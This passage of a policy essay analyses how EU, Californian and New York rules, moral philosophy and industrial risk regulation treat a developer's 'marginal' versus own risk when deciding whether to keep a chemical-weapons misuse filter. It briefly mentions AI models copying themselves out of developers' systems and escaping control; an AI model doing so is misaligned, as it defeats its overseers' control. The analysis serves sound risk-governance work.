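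The Code treats the developer's effect on everyone else separately. A signatory must tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, how its work materially changes the wider risk landscape. Examples include a more efficient model design, or a technique that makes it easier to train models across many sites. Such changes could increase the risk that A causes through others, the bracketed term in the formula for marginal share. A must report them, but its decision to proceed depends on the risks from its own model. HSE divided responsibility between the railway operator and the government in much the same way.

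A's case involves chemical weapons risk, which the Code always requires developers to assess. The Code's main description of this risk covers any risk "from enabling" a chemical attack, and A's model could enable one regardless of B's. The description adds that the risk "includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A might argue that B has already lowered them, but the Code treats such examples as non-exhaustive. The Code's description of loss of control contains no comparative wording.

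### Comparisons the Code permits

The Code lets a signatory do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For instance, it need not appoint outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report on the model, but it must still have appropriate safety measures.

A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has passed the Code's full assessment and the AI Office has received the report.
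- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then score no higher on relevant tests, unless the difference is negligible, or is minor and does not materially increase the risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario, and it must have no known difference, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

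B's model fails the third condition because it gives anyone who asks help making a chemical weapon. If B's model is closed, A probably cannot meet the second condition either. The Code assumes that a signatory knows enough about its own models to meet that condition, and *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, illustrates the provision with one company's family of models. A company that has shown its largest model to be safe could rely on that work for a smaller one with similar safeguards. This provision allows a lighter process because another model is safe, unlike company clauses, which allow weaker safeguards because a rival's model is dangerous.

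The Code's rule on security is closer to the companies' approach. It does not require a signatory to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption is based on how much risk the theft would add. For theft, this reasoning is mostly sound, as it is in Google DeepMind's similar provision.

The Code's exemption is narrower than Google DeepMind's, because a model that only equals an open-weight model still needs protection, and a poorly secured closed model never counts as the comparison. The Code does not say whether a model must be inferior in every capability to qualify. If A's model were worse than B's at most things but better at chemistry, exempting it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

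The exemption is too broad in one respect, because the security measures it covers include isolating a model so that it cannot copy itself out of the developer's systems. B's open-weight model makes A's less worth stealing, but A's model could still cause harm if it escaped. A would still have to address loss of control through its safety measures, so the gap may be small in practice.

### Whether the EU lets A drop the filter

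Williams and colleagues think the Code appears to allow comparison with open models for security measures, but that its position on safety measures, such as misuse filters, is less clear. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the chapter, so the uncertainty is not just an outsider's misreading.

The structure of the Code counts against A. The drafters wrote a security exemption based on a comparison with other models into one commitment, but included no equivalent in the commitment on safety measures immediately before it. They evidently could have made such a comparison decisive there too if they had wanted to.

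A's best reply is that signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. These may include risk estimates as well as capabilities, so A could propose an estimate that leaves out any help B's model already gives, though it would have to justify this to the AI Office. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that they use different baselines. But a criterion that ignores any harm a rival's model could also cause does not really measure the risk stemming from A's model.

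At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office stressed that companies should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This does not ban the clauses, but it makes them hard to use routinely, because a comparable model with weaker safeguards may be available most of the time, which would not be exceptional.

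Which clauses the AI Office meant is less certain. In that account, they cover a provider that considers "changing its safety approach" because of competitors, a description that would cover A's filter. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) instead describes providers that consider "advancing model capabilities", which is closer to Anthropic's argument for continuing to develop models while others do.

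Enforcement may soon test A's interpretation. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California's exclusion for public information

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying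 out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers own risk, meaning what the developer's own conduct contributes, but only for very large incidents. Read naturally, "materially contribute" can include contributing to a disaster that would have happened anyway. If a terrorist uses A's model for an essential step, A's model has contributed even if B's would have worked equally well. Courts used similar reasoning in the asbestos cases when they held an employer liable for materially increasing a worker's risk.

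SB 53 has a baseline that excludes rivals' models. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from information that a model provides if the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A can therefore cite a textbook or a website as an existing source of the information, but not B's model, whether that model is open or closed.

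If half of A's instructions are in textbooks, the exclusion removes the risk from that half, but the risk from the other half counts in full, no matter how many rival models could supply it. This differs from subtracting one risk from another. Because the exclusion covers only information, it does not help a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack itself.

A separate exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. B's model would presumably count as other software. If someone misused both models and A's did the difficult part, A could not rely on this exclusion.

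So in California A must treat the chemical weapons risk as its own, but it may not have to keep the filter. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards, but it sets no minimum level of protection. A could publish a framework that allows it to drop the filter after a rival's release, and then drop it. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so A could not tell the public that its model poses no catastrophic risk of this kind merely because B's model gives the same help.

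A company that operates in both places may find it simplest to write one framework for both, as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does for an imaginary developer. If A did this, it would need to meet both the Code's acceptance test and California's disclosure rules, and the Code would be the greater obstacle to dropping the filter.

### New York's change of wording

Developer A would have had a better argument under the original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". If another person inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. A could have argued that its filter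 would prevent nothing, because the attacker would have used B's model instead. On that reading, the definition would have taken into account the safeguard's effect on total risk.

The same version prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 does not directly limit deployment.

The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, no longer contains either the wording that best supported a comparison with rivals or the rule that would have made the definition matter most. It closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk, including "materially contribute" and the exclusion for information available from a source other than a foundation model. The answer for A is therefore the same in New York as in California.

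### If the help is available elsewhere

The answers change with where else a misuser can get the same help.

| Where else the help is available | EU: must A keep the risk from its model acceptable? | EU Code: must A protect the model against theft? | California, and New York from 2027: does the risk count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An equally capable closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
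| An equally capable open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A more capable open-weight model | Yes, unless A's model is no longer among the most advanced | No | Yes |
| A public website | Yes, but A can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models | Yes | No |

An equally capable rival model does not change any of the answers. A public website does change the answer in the American states, so B's model could affect it there indirectly. If someone asks B's model for the chemical guidance and posts the response on a public forum, A could argue that the information is now available from another source, because the forum is not a foundation model. A court might reply that the information still came from a foundation model, but the exclusion depends on where people can find it, not on who or what first produced it.

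## How the risks of several developers add up

The EU's Code, the American statutes and the companies' own frameworks all assess developers one at a time. Whether this keeps total risk low depends on whether each developer keeps its own risk low or only its marginal share. All harm that comes about through AI models counts towards at least one developer's own risk, so if a handful of developers each keep their own risk low, the total risk from their models is also low. But the total can be high even when every developer's marginal share is zero.

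### Why marginal shares need not sum to the total

Suppose again that misusers attempt ten serious attacks a year, and that each attack has a 1% chance of success with help from an unsafeguarded model and a 0.1% chance without it. Developers A and B offer equally capable models without safeguards, and anyone refused by one model switches to the other. Misusers then succeed an average of 0.10 times a year. Without help from either model, they would succeed 0.01 times a year, so the two models together add 0.09 successful attacks a year.

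If only one of A and B installs a perfect safeguard, its misusers move to the other and the total stays at 0.10. Each developer's marginal share is therefore zero, even though the total would fall by 0.09 if both installed one. A regulator who added up the two marginal shares would wrongly conclude that the models did no harm.

The opposite error occurs when models help a misuser only in combination. Suppose that neither model helps alone but the pair adds 0.09 attacks a year, an extreme version of what Jones and colleagues found in their experiment. Either developer could prevent all of the added harm by itself, so each marginal share is 0.09. The shares sum to 0.18, twice the harm that the models add.

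The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a method from game theory for dividing a joint effect into parts that sum to the whole. Each developer's share is the amount it adds to the total when it enters the market, averaged over every order in which the developers could enter one after another. With the two interchangeable models, the first developer to enter adds 0.09 and the second adds nothing, so each developer's average is 0.045.

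The shares can be unequal. If B's model gives misusers only a 0.5% chance of success, B adds 0.04 when it enters first and nothing when it enters second, because misusers already have a better model. A adds 0.09 when it enters first and 0.05 when it enters second. The averages, 0.07 for A and 0.02 for B, again sum to 0.09.

The Shapley value is a reasonable way to split costs among developers, but a poor guide to whether a safeguard is worth installing. It assigns two equally capable developers, A and B, 0.045 attacks a year each, whether their models are interchangeable or work only in combination. But if only A installs a safeguard, it prevents no attacks when the models are interchangeable and 0.09 a year when attackers need both.

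The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same objection to equal shares in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". He imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft, whom four people can save by standing on a platform. Four volunteers are already available. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If each of five rescuers gets credit for an equal share of the hundred lives, the fifth should join, because twenty is more than ten. The ten other people would then die needlessly.

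Equal shares can also make a contribution look too small. In a second case, the rescue needs four people and only four are available, one of whom could save fifty people elsewhere instead. An equal share of the hundred lives is only twenty-five, so someone counting equal shares would leave, and fifty more people would die than if they had stayed. The Shapley value gives the same shares, twenty lives in the first case and twenty-five in the second, so both objections apply to it. Parfit thinks what counts is the difference a person's action makes to the outcome. Here he agrees with the companies that look at marginal shares.

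### Acts that make no difference alone

Parfit disagrees with them about what he calls the second mistake, which is to think that only the effects of a single act can make that act right or wrong. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference given the other. If only the effects of each shot counted, neither gunman would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

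Developers A and B are in a similar position. Neither increases the number of attacks given what the other does, but together they add 0.09 a year. Parfit defines the harmful set as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is A and B. A third developer whose model already has a perfect safeguard is not a member, because it had nothing to change.

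A developer that relaxes a safeguard only after a rival's release is a harder case. Parfit imagines that X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully, and that Y then kills him painlessly. The man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so together they harm him. In a variant, Y acts only because the man is already dying, and kills him as an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else's life. In that case, X alone harms the man, and Y does the right thing.

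A company with a clause like OpenAI's could compare itself to Y in the variant. It keeps its safeguard until a rival releases a model without one, so nobody would have suffered if the rival had kept its own. However, Y saves a life, while a company that drops a safeguard may only save money. The comparison also fails if two companies each drop a safeguard because they expect the other to. If each would have kept its safeguard had the other done so, either could have prevented the harm by keeping its own.

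Four years later, Parfit withdrew part of the argument in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He still holds that the two gunmen together act wrongly, but he now denies that either does so individually, if one judges their acts by all the facts. In the ordinary sense of "wrong", which involves blame, whether an act is wrong depends on what the person had reason to believe. A gunman who does not know about the other expects to kill, so he acts wrongly in this sense. If the two agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because this made the other more likely to shoot.

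On this later view, A's decision depends on what it has reason to expect from B. If safeguards cost nothing, A should install one on the slightest chance that B will do the same, since it can do no harm and might do good. But safeguards do cost something. Suppose that running one is as bad as 0.01 attacks a year. Adding the cost to the harm gives these totals:

| | B has a safeguard | B has no safeguard |
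|---|---|---|
| A has a safeguard | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| A has no safeguard | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If neither developer has a safeguard, one that installs a safeguard alone makes matters slightly worse, although both would do far better if both installed one. Parfit calls this a coordination problem. A's safeguard prevents 0.09 attacks a year if B also installs one, and none otherwise, so it is worth its cost if the chance that B will install one is above one in nine. If that chance is one in two, the expected benefit is 0.045 attacks prevented a year, the same as the Shapley value. A company that says only "our safeguard would change nothing" is assuming there is no chance that the other developer will install one.

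Philosophers still disagree about the gunmen. Petersson (2004) observes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit's original argument rests mainly on intuitions about harms where more people act than the harm requires. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects the idea that the effects of a group of acts directly make one of them wrong, and suggests that an act's wrongness depends on the intentions of those who act. On that view, a company that drops a filter to save money would be easier to defend than the gunmen, because it does not want anyone to be attacked, while both gunmen may mean to kill. Parfit's example gives a strong reason not to infer that an act is innocent because it made no difference, but it does not prove that every developer without a safeguard is to blame.

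### How small increases accumulate

The other three mistakes are to dismiss tiny chances, tiny effects and imperceptible effects as too small to matter. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. Suppose there are 100 reactors with 1,000 components each, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. In ten days the engineers would run that risk a million times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

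An action's effect on each person can be small because it is spread across many people. Parfit describes a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty soldiers. No soldier notices the extra thousandth of a pint from any one person, but together the pints relieve everyone's thirst. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) discusses the same problem for the many people who suffered slight, allegedly imperceptible harm after the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal toxic leak. The problem also arises when an AI model slightly increases the danger to a whole population.

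AI developers also take small risks repeatedly. Suppose each new model raises total risk by 10% from its level just before release. After ten releases, total risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. After twenty, it is about 6.7 times as high. Yet no release looks worse than the one before, because each is compared with a baseline that includes the risk added by earlier releases.

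A developer can get around such a test without meaning to. A single model that increased total risk by 61% would fail a 10% limit, but five successive releases that each increased it by 10% would all pass and raise the total by the same amount. Limiting how fast each company may add risk would not be enough either, because total risk also depends on the number of companies. If ten companies each add 1% a month, total risk grows by about 10% a month and more than triples within a year.

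In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga warn that when baselines include the most dangerous existing models, each model may look safe because it adds only a little risk, while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to state which kind of baseline they use and to be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially, as in the 10% example.

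Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, after the frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Gradual growth is less likely than a sudden drop in standards to provoke a public backlash, though a visible incident could still draw attention to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists shifting baselines among the field's unsolved problems. All of these are warnings about what the rule permits, not measurements showing that total risk has grown this way.

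Limiting the absolute increase in risk, instead of the percentage increase, partly solves this problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours thresholds based on added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If total risk starts at 0.10 attacks a year and each release may add at most 0.01, ten releases can raise it to 0.20. Under the 10% rule, ten releases can raise it to 0.26, with the tenth alone adding 0.024. An absolute limit per release therefore slows the growth, but the total can still rise indefinitely as more releases follow.

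Tse and colleagues defend comparing models with existing tools. They argue that an open-weight model adds little net risk if it only repeats what people can already do easily elsewhere, and that most evaluations do not measure this systematically. They would reserve the most intensive testing for releases that go beyond the best closed models, and use lighter measures for those well below them. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce testing effort, but it focuses on the largest increases in risk without limiting the total. As the best closed models improve, an unchanged open model moves into a lighter testing category even though it can still cause the same harm.

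### What follows from having few developers

Only three to ten companies develop the most advanced models, depending on how one counts. Some critics of marginal risk infer that one developer's marginal share can be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. They add that if the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it would hardly be acceptable.

The inference is nearly right when the risks are small and independent. If each of *N* developers has a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, and each developer's marginal share, the amount it adds to that total, is *q*·(1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1). With three developers at 1% each, the total is 2.97% and each marginal share is 0.98%, about a third of the total. With ten, the total is 9.56% and each share is 0.91%, slightly less than a tenth.

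It breaks down when the risk is high. Suppose that three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first such AI determines whether humanity survives, because a well-behaved one would prevent dangerous later ones, and there is a 90% chance that it is not well behaved. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of extinction is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With two developers, the figures are 96% and 86.4%.

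The first developer therefore adds 72 percentage points, the second 14.4, and the third only 2.88, one thirty-first of the total. This disproves the general inference, but it also shows an alarming problem with marginal shares. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that, given the other two, it adds less than three points to a nearly 90% chance that everyone dies.

| Case | Total added risk | Marginal share of each developer | Sum of the shares |
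|---|---|---|---|
| Two interchangeable models, full switching | 0.09 attacks a year | 0 | 0 |
| Two models that help only in combination | 0.09 attacks a year | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Three developers with a 1% chance of catastrophe each | 2.97% | 0.98% | 2.94% |
| Ten developers with a 1% chance each | 9.56% | 0.91% | 9.14% |
| Three developers in the extinction example | 89.28% | 2.88% | 8.64% |

The critics' arithmetic therefore works for accidents, which add up, and for losses of control that are unlikely and unrelated. It doesn't work for misuse, because a developer's marginal share of the risk can fall to zero if misusers can switch to another developer's model. It also leaves out shared flaws, which make the marginal shares smaller, and competitive pressure, which makes them larger.

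### How radiation and air pollution rules limit both

Regulators in other fields dealt with the same harm coming from several sources long before AI. Virtually all national radiation rules are based on recommendations from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body founded in 1928. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* combines three controls.

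The first is optimisation, which resembles ALARP. Those responsible for a source of radiation must keep the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. Optimising for everyone together could still leave a few people with high doses, so a second control, the dose constraint, caps the dose any individual may receive from one source, and planners must reject any option that exceeds it. The third, the dose limit, caps a person's total dose from all regulated sources, apart from their own medical treatment.

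Radiopaedia's *Dose limits* (2017) gives the limit for members of the public as 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert, the unit of radiation dose. The constraint for a single source has varied more. NEI Magazine, reporting on a draft of ICRP's recommendations, gave 0.3 mSv a year as the earlier proposal but wrote that ICRP was moving towards 1 mSv, the same as the limit. In the final version, ICRP expects national authorities to play a major role in choosing the value.

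The choice affects how well the constraint keeps a person's total dose within the limit. Three sources at 0.3 mSv each give one person 0.9 mSv, which is within the limit, but four give 1.2 mSv, which exceeds it. If the constraint were 1 mSv, two sources at that level would exceed the limit. In practice, few people live near several large sources, and NEI Magazine expected the difference to have little effect on public exposure from the nuclear industry. Distance does not offer the same protection with AI, because a misuser can usually reach every developer's models from one place.

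Adding doses makes sense because ICRP assumes that added risk is proportional to added dose, even at low doses. It puts the combined harm from cancer and inherited illness at about 5% per sievert. At that rate, a year at the public limit carries a risk of roughly 1 in 20,000, and a year at 0.3 mSv about 1 in 67,000. Doses can be added without deciding which source came first or what a person's dose would have been if one plant had closed.

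Applicants for air pollution permits in England also assess their site's own emissions first and then the total. Under the Environment Agency's *Air emissions risk assessment for your environmental permit*, they begin with the "process contribution", the concentration of a pollutant that their site adds to the air. They can stop there if it is below 1% of the long-term standard and below 10% of the short-term one. Otherwise they must add the pollution already present. They must then commission detailed computer modelling unless the long-term total is below 70% of the standard and the site also passes a short-term test.

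The annual limit for nitrogen dioxide is 40 micrograms per cubic metre of air. If a factory would add 2 micrograms, or 5% of the limit, to air that already contains 20, the total of 22 passes the long-term test. If the air contains 30, the factory's owner needs detailed modelling. If it contains 39, the factory would push the total over the limit, and the owner must also do a cost-benefit analysis, which might lead to new equipment. The owner of the same factory therefore has to do more when the surrounding air is dirtier, whereas the AI companies' clauses let a developer do less when the market is more dangerous.

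The permit system can also miss the combined effect of many small contributions. AQTAG, an advisory group on air quality, considers that a contribution below 1% of the standard is unlikely to have a significant effect on its own on a protected European nature site, whatever the background level. A hundred applicants that each added 0.9% would all pass this first test, but together they would use up 90% of the standard. The Environment Agency partly addresses this for the most strictly protected nature sites by requiring applicants to consider the combined impact of all permits, plans and projects. Scotland uses the same 1% and 10% thresholds, according to SEPA's *Air emissions risk assessment for environmental permits*.

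An applicant whose site could push the total over a standard may avoid the cost-benefit analysis if its contribution is insignificant compared with other contributors, an exception that AI companies might recognise. The Environment Agency tells applicants who think this exception applies to contact it rather than decide for themselves. Whatever the background level, the site must normally meet the emission levels that the best available techniques can achieve, or formally request an exemption.

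### Dividing a total limit among AI developers

Suppose a government limited the chance of AI models causing a certain kind of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year. The limit would have to cover all developers together, so an equal split among five would allow each 1 in 50,000. Ziosi and colleagues cite 1 in 10,000 a year as a British criterion for nuclear plants, but it applies to each plant, so ten plants that only just met it would have a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000.

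The division works only if the allowance applies to own-undertaking risk. If the ten attempts a year in the earlier example were attempts at such a catastrophe, spread evenly over five unsafeguarded models with full switching, the total risk would be 0.10 a year, a thousand times the limit. Yet each developer's marginal share would be zero, so all five would comply with an allowance of 1 in 50,000 if it applied to marginal shares. Each developer's own-undertaking risk would be 0.02 a year, a thousand times its allowance, so a regulator using that measure could see that all five were in breach.

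The method also lets the regulator identify a developer that refuses to install safeguards. If four of the five developers install perfect safeguards, their misusers all move to the fifth, whose own risk rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The total stays the same, but the regulator now knows where to intervene. The regulator does not need to know whether the developers' failures are independent, because the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. If a misuser combines two models, the harm counts towards both developers' own risk, so the sum overestimates the total risk.

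The allowance has to cover a company's activities over a whole year, not each release, or a developer with ten releases could use it ten times. A regulator also has to plan for new developers. If a sixth developer received 1 in 50,000 like the others, the combined allowance would rise to about 1 in 8,300. The regulator could instead reduce everyone's share to 1 in 60,000, or assume ten developers from the start and allow each 1 in 100,000.

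An equal split might seem unfair to a company with most of the customers. The regulator could instead divide the total in proportion to each developer's number of users, or let developers who can reduce risk cheaply sell part of their allowance to others. The Shapley value, which was designed for dividing a total, could help. The regulator would have to repeat its checks under any split, because a developer that changes nothing can exceed its allowance when misusers move to it from better-guarded rivals.

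Whoever sets the limit must be able to see every developer's risk estimates, revise the shares and enforce them against a company that disagrees. No developer has these powers over its competitors. The EU's AI Office may come closest to this role, because it receives reports from every company that signs the Code, but the Code sets no numerical total for it to divide among them. A national regulator would also have trouble overseeing developers abroad. Parfit uses the spread of nuclear weapons to illustrate how hard such problems are to solve without a world government.

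Without a regulator, each company chooses its own limit. If five companies each adopted 1 in 10,000, believing it was the right limit for society, the combined risk could reach 1 in 2,000 even though all five stayed within their limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies instead tried to allow for one another's future models, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Williams and colleagues point out that gradual growth in the total risk is more likely to go unnoticed if nobody is responsible for monitoring it.

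Companies could solve part of this problem by agreement. Parfit describes a conditional promise, in which each party promises to do its share if all the others promise the same. Developers A and B could remove the full 0.09 this way, and neither would have to pay for a safeguard that the other made useless. They would have to trust or verify each other, and agreement is harder to reach with more parties. For misuse, a single outsider could undo most of the benefit by publishing the weights of an equally capable model.

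Measuring such small risks would be difficult even for a regulator with full powers. A developer with a true risk of 1 in 500 a year would have a 98% chance of a spotless record after ten years, which would look the same as the record of a developer at 1 in 50,000. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Radiation regulators avoid much of this difficulty by limiting dose, which instruments can measure. The nearest substitute in AI is a model's capability, which Raman and colleagues call an imperfect proxy for risk.

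The Environment Agency tells applicants who lack suitable data on their air emissions to use worst-case estimates. If they cannot identify everything in a mixture of organic vapours, they must treat the unknown part as pure benzene, which causes cancer, unless they can justify another assumption. An AI regulator could borrow this rule by assuming that an untested model gives misusers as much help as the most dangerous model known, until its developer provides evidence that it does not.

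## The ALARP judgment under each reading

A limit on own-undertaking risk caps the risk a developer may create, but ALARP can require further safeguards even from a developer within that limit. Developer A could weigh the cost of its filter against the fall in its own risk, Δ*O*, or against the fall in total risk, Δ*T*. The two comparisons can give very different results, as the earlier misuse example shows once prices are added.

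### The cost comparison

In that example, a rival has taken half the misusers, and four in five of the people A refuses turn to it. A's filter therefore lowers A's own risk by 0.05 attacks a year and total risk by 0.009. Suppose each attack kills 1,000 people and the filter costs £300 million a year.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives the current official cost to society of one fatal workplace injury as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is the value placed on the lost life, and the rest covers items such as lost output and medical and legal costs. At that figure, one attack costs about £2.26 billion.

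| | Own risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in attacks a year | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Fall in expected deaths a year | 50 | 9 |
| Value of that fall | £113 million | £20 million |
| Cost of the filter divided by that value | 2.65 | 14.7 |

If a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, A must install the filter when it measures the benefit as the reduction in its own risk, but may leave it out when it measures the benefit as the reduction in total risk.

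This result depends little on the price put on a death. If A included only the value of the lost life, the ratios would be 3.5 and 19.7. HSE's draft *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) also counts injuries, emergency services' work, evacuation and decontamination as harm averted. But even 5,000 injuries per attack, each keeping someone off work for a week or more, would raise the benefit by only about 10%.

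The checklist is stricter about costs. A may count only costs that it bears itself, and it must subtract any savings. If the filter refuses a chemist's legitimate question, the time the chemist loses does not count. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, does accept lost profit as part of the sacrifice in its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. On that basis, A could include the income it loses when the filter drives honest customers away.

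### Which disproportion factor applies

The factor of ten goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested the rules of thumb that nuclear inspectors start from. ONR still gives his figures, which range from about two to about ten for risks to the public. HSE's draft checklist uses the example of an explosion that would kill 20 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Preventing it over the plant's 25-year life is worth £8,200, and HSE thinks a factor above ten is unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

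The factor can exceed ten, however. Slides from a 2006 meeting of the pipeline operators' association, UKOPA (2006), describe it as rarely above about 30. In the example, the choice between own risk and total risk matters only if the factor lies between 2.65 and 14.7. A may omit the filter at a factor of two and must install it at 30, whichever risk it weighs.

The right factor depends on how high the risk is to begin with, and the risk in this example looks quite different for an individual than for society. If all the attacks took place in Britain, A's own risk would be 50 deaths a year among nearly 70 million people, or about 1 in 1.4 million for each person. That is close to the risk of dying in a gas fire, explosion or poisoning in the late 1990s, which HSE put at 1 in 1.5 million. A factor of two would be normal for a risk this small.

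But HSE also considers the chance of many people dying at once, which it calls societal risk. HSE's circular *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, which it has since replaced, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, so for 1,000 deaths it is 1 in 100,000 a year. Where several sites add to the same local risk, HSE allows a combined risk ten times as high. A's own risk is 1 in 20 a year, which is 5,000 times the 1,000-death limit for one site. Total risk is 1 in 10 a year, which is 1,000 times the corresponding limit for several sites.

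HSE told its inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately and to require a measure if either risk made it reasonably practicable. That supports a factor of at least ten. The cost comparison may even be irrelevant, because HSE told operators of chemical sites, in guidance it has also withdrawn, to reduce intolerable risks almost regardless of cost. But under the same guidance, inspectors would not force operators to reduce risks that were high only in the societal sense. HSE wrote these limits for large industrial sites, so they are at most a rough guide to how a regulator might treat an AI developer.

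These figures expose a weakness in using ALARP for rare catastrophes. If A's own risk were exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000, removing it entirely would be worth about £22,600 a year, and even a disproportion factor of ten would require A to spend no more than £226,000 a year. A cost comparison would rule out almost any serious safeguard, so most of the protection has to come from the limit itself. The ratios in the table would stay the same if attacks were a hundred times rarer and the filter a hundred times cheaper, but few safeguards against mass murder are likely to be that cheap.

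To be consistent, a developer that counts Δ*T* as the benefit should also use the level of total risk to set the factor. In the example, total risk is twice A's own. A rival's careless release shrinks the filter's effect on total risk, but it also raises total risk, which is a reason for a higher factor. If the factor rose from 10 to 15, A would have to install the filter on either reading.

### How much switching it takes

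The fraction of refused misusers who switch to the rival, *d*, heavily affects the fall in total risk but has no effect on the fall in own risk.

| Switching (*d*) | Fall in total risk, attacks a year | Value | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | £102 million | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0225 | £51 million | 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.0135 | £31 million | 9.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.009 | £20 million | 14.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.0045 | £10 million | 29 |
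| 1 | 0 | £0 | No benefit |

With a factor of ten, the answer flips when *d* reaches about 0.71. Below that, A must install the filter whichever risk it weighs.

Even if *d* is 0.8, A would struggle to persuade an inspector. HSE warns in the draft checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the duty holder has used the extreme value, a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not compelling evidence against a measure. A's ratio of 14.7 is only about 1.5 times the disproportion factor of ten. A would need a ratio of 30 to clear the margin, so it would have to show that at least 90% of refused misusers switch. No developer has published an estimate of *d*.

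These figures also assume that the rival's model is as useful to misusers as A's. If it gives them only half the chance of success, the filter lowers total risk by 0.029 attacks a year when *d* is 0.8. That reduction is worth £66 million, and the ratio falls to 4.6. Even if every refused misuser switches to the rival's model, the ratio is only 5.3, so A must install the filter on either reading. The choice of reading therefore affects whether a developer must install the filter only if nearly all refused misusers switch and the rival's model is nearly as useful to them.

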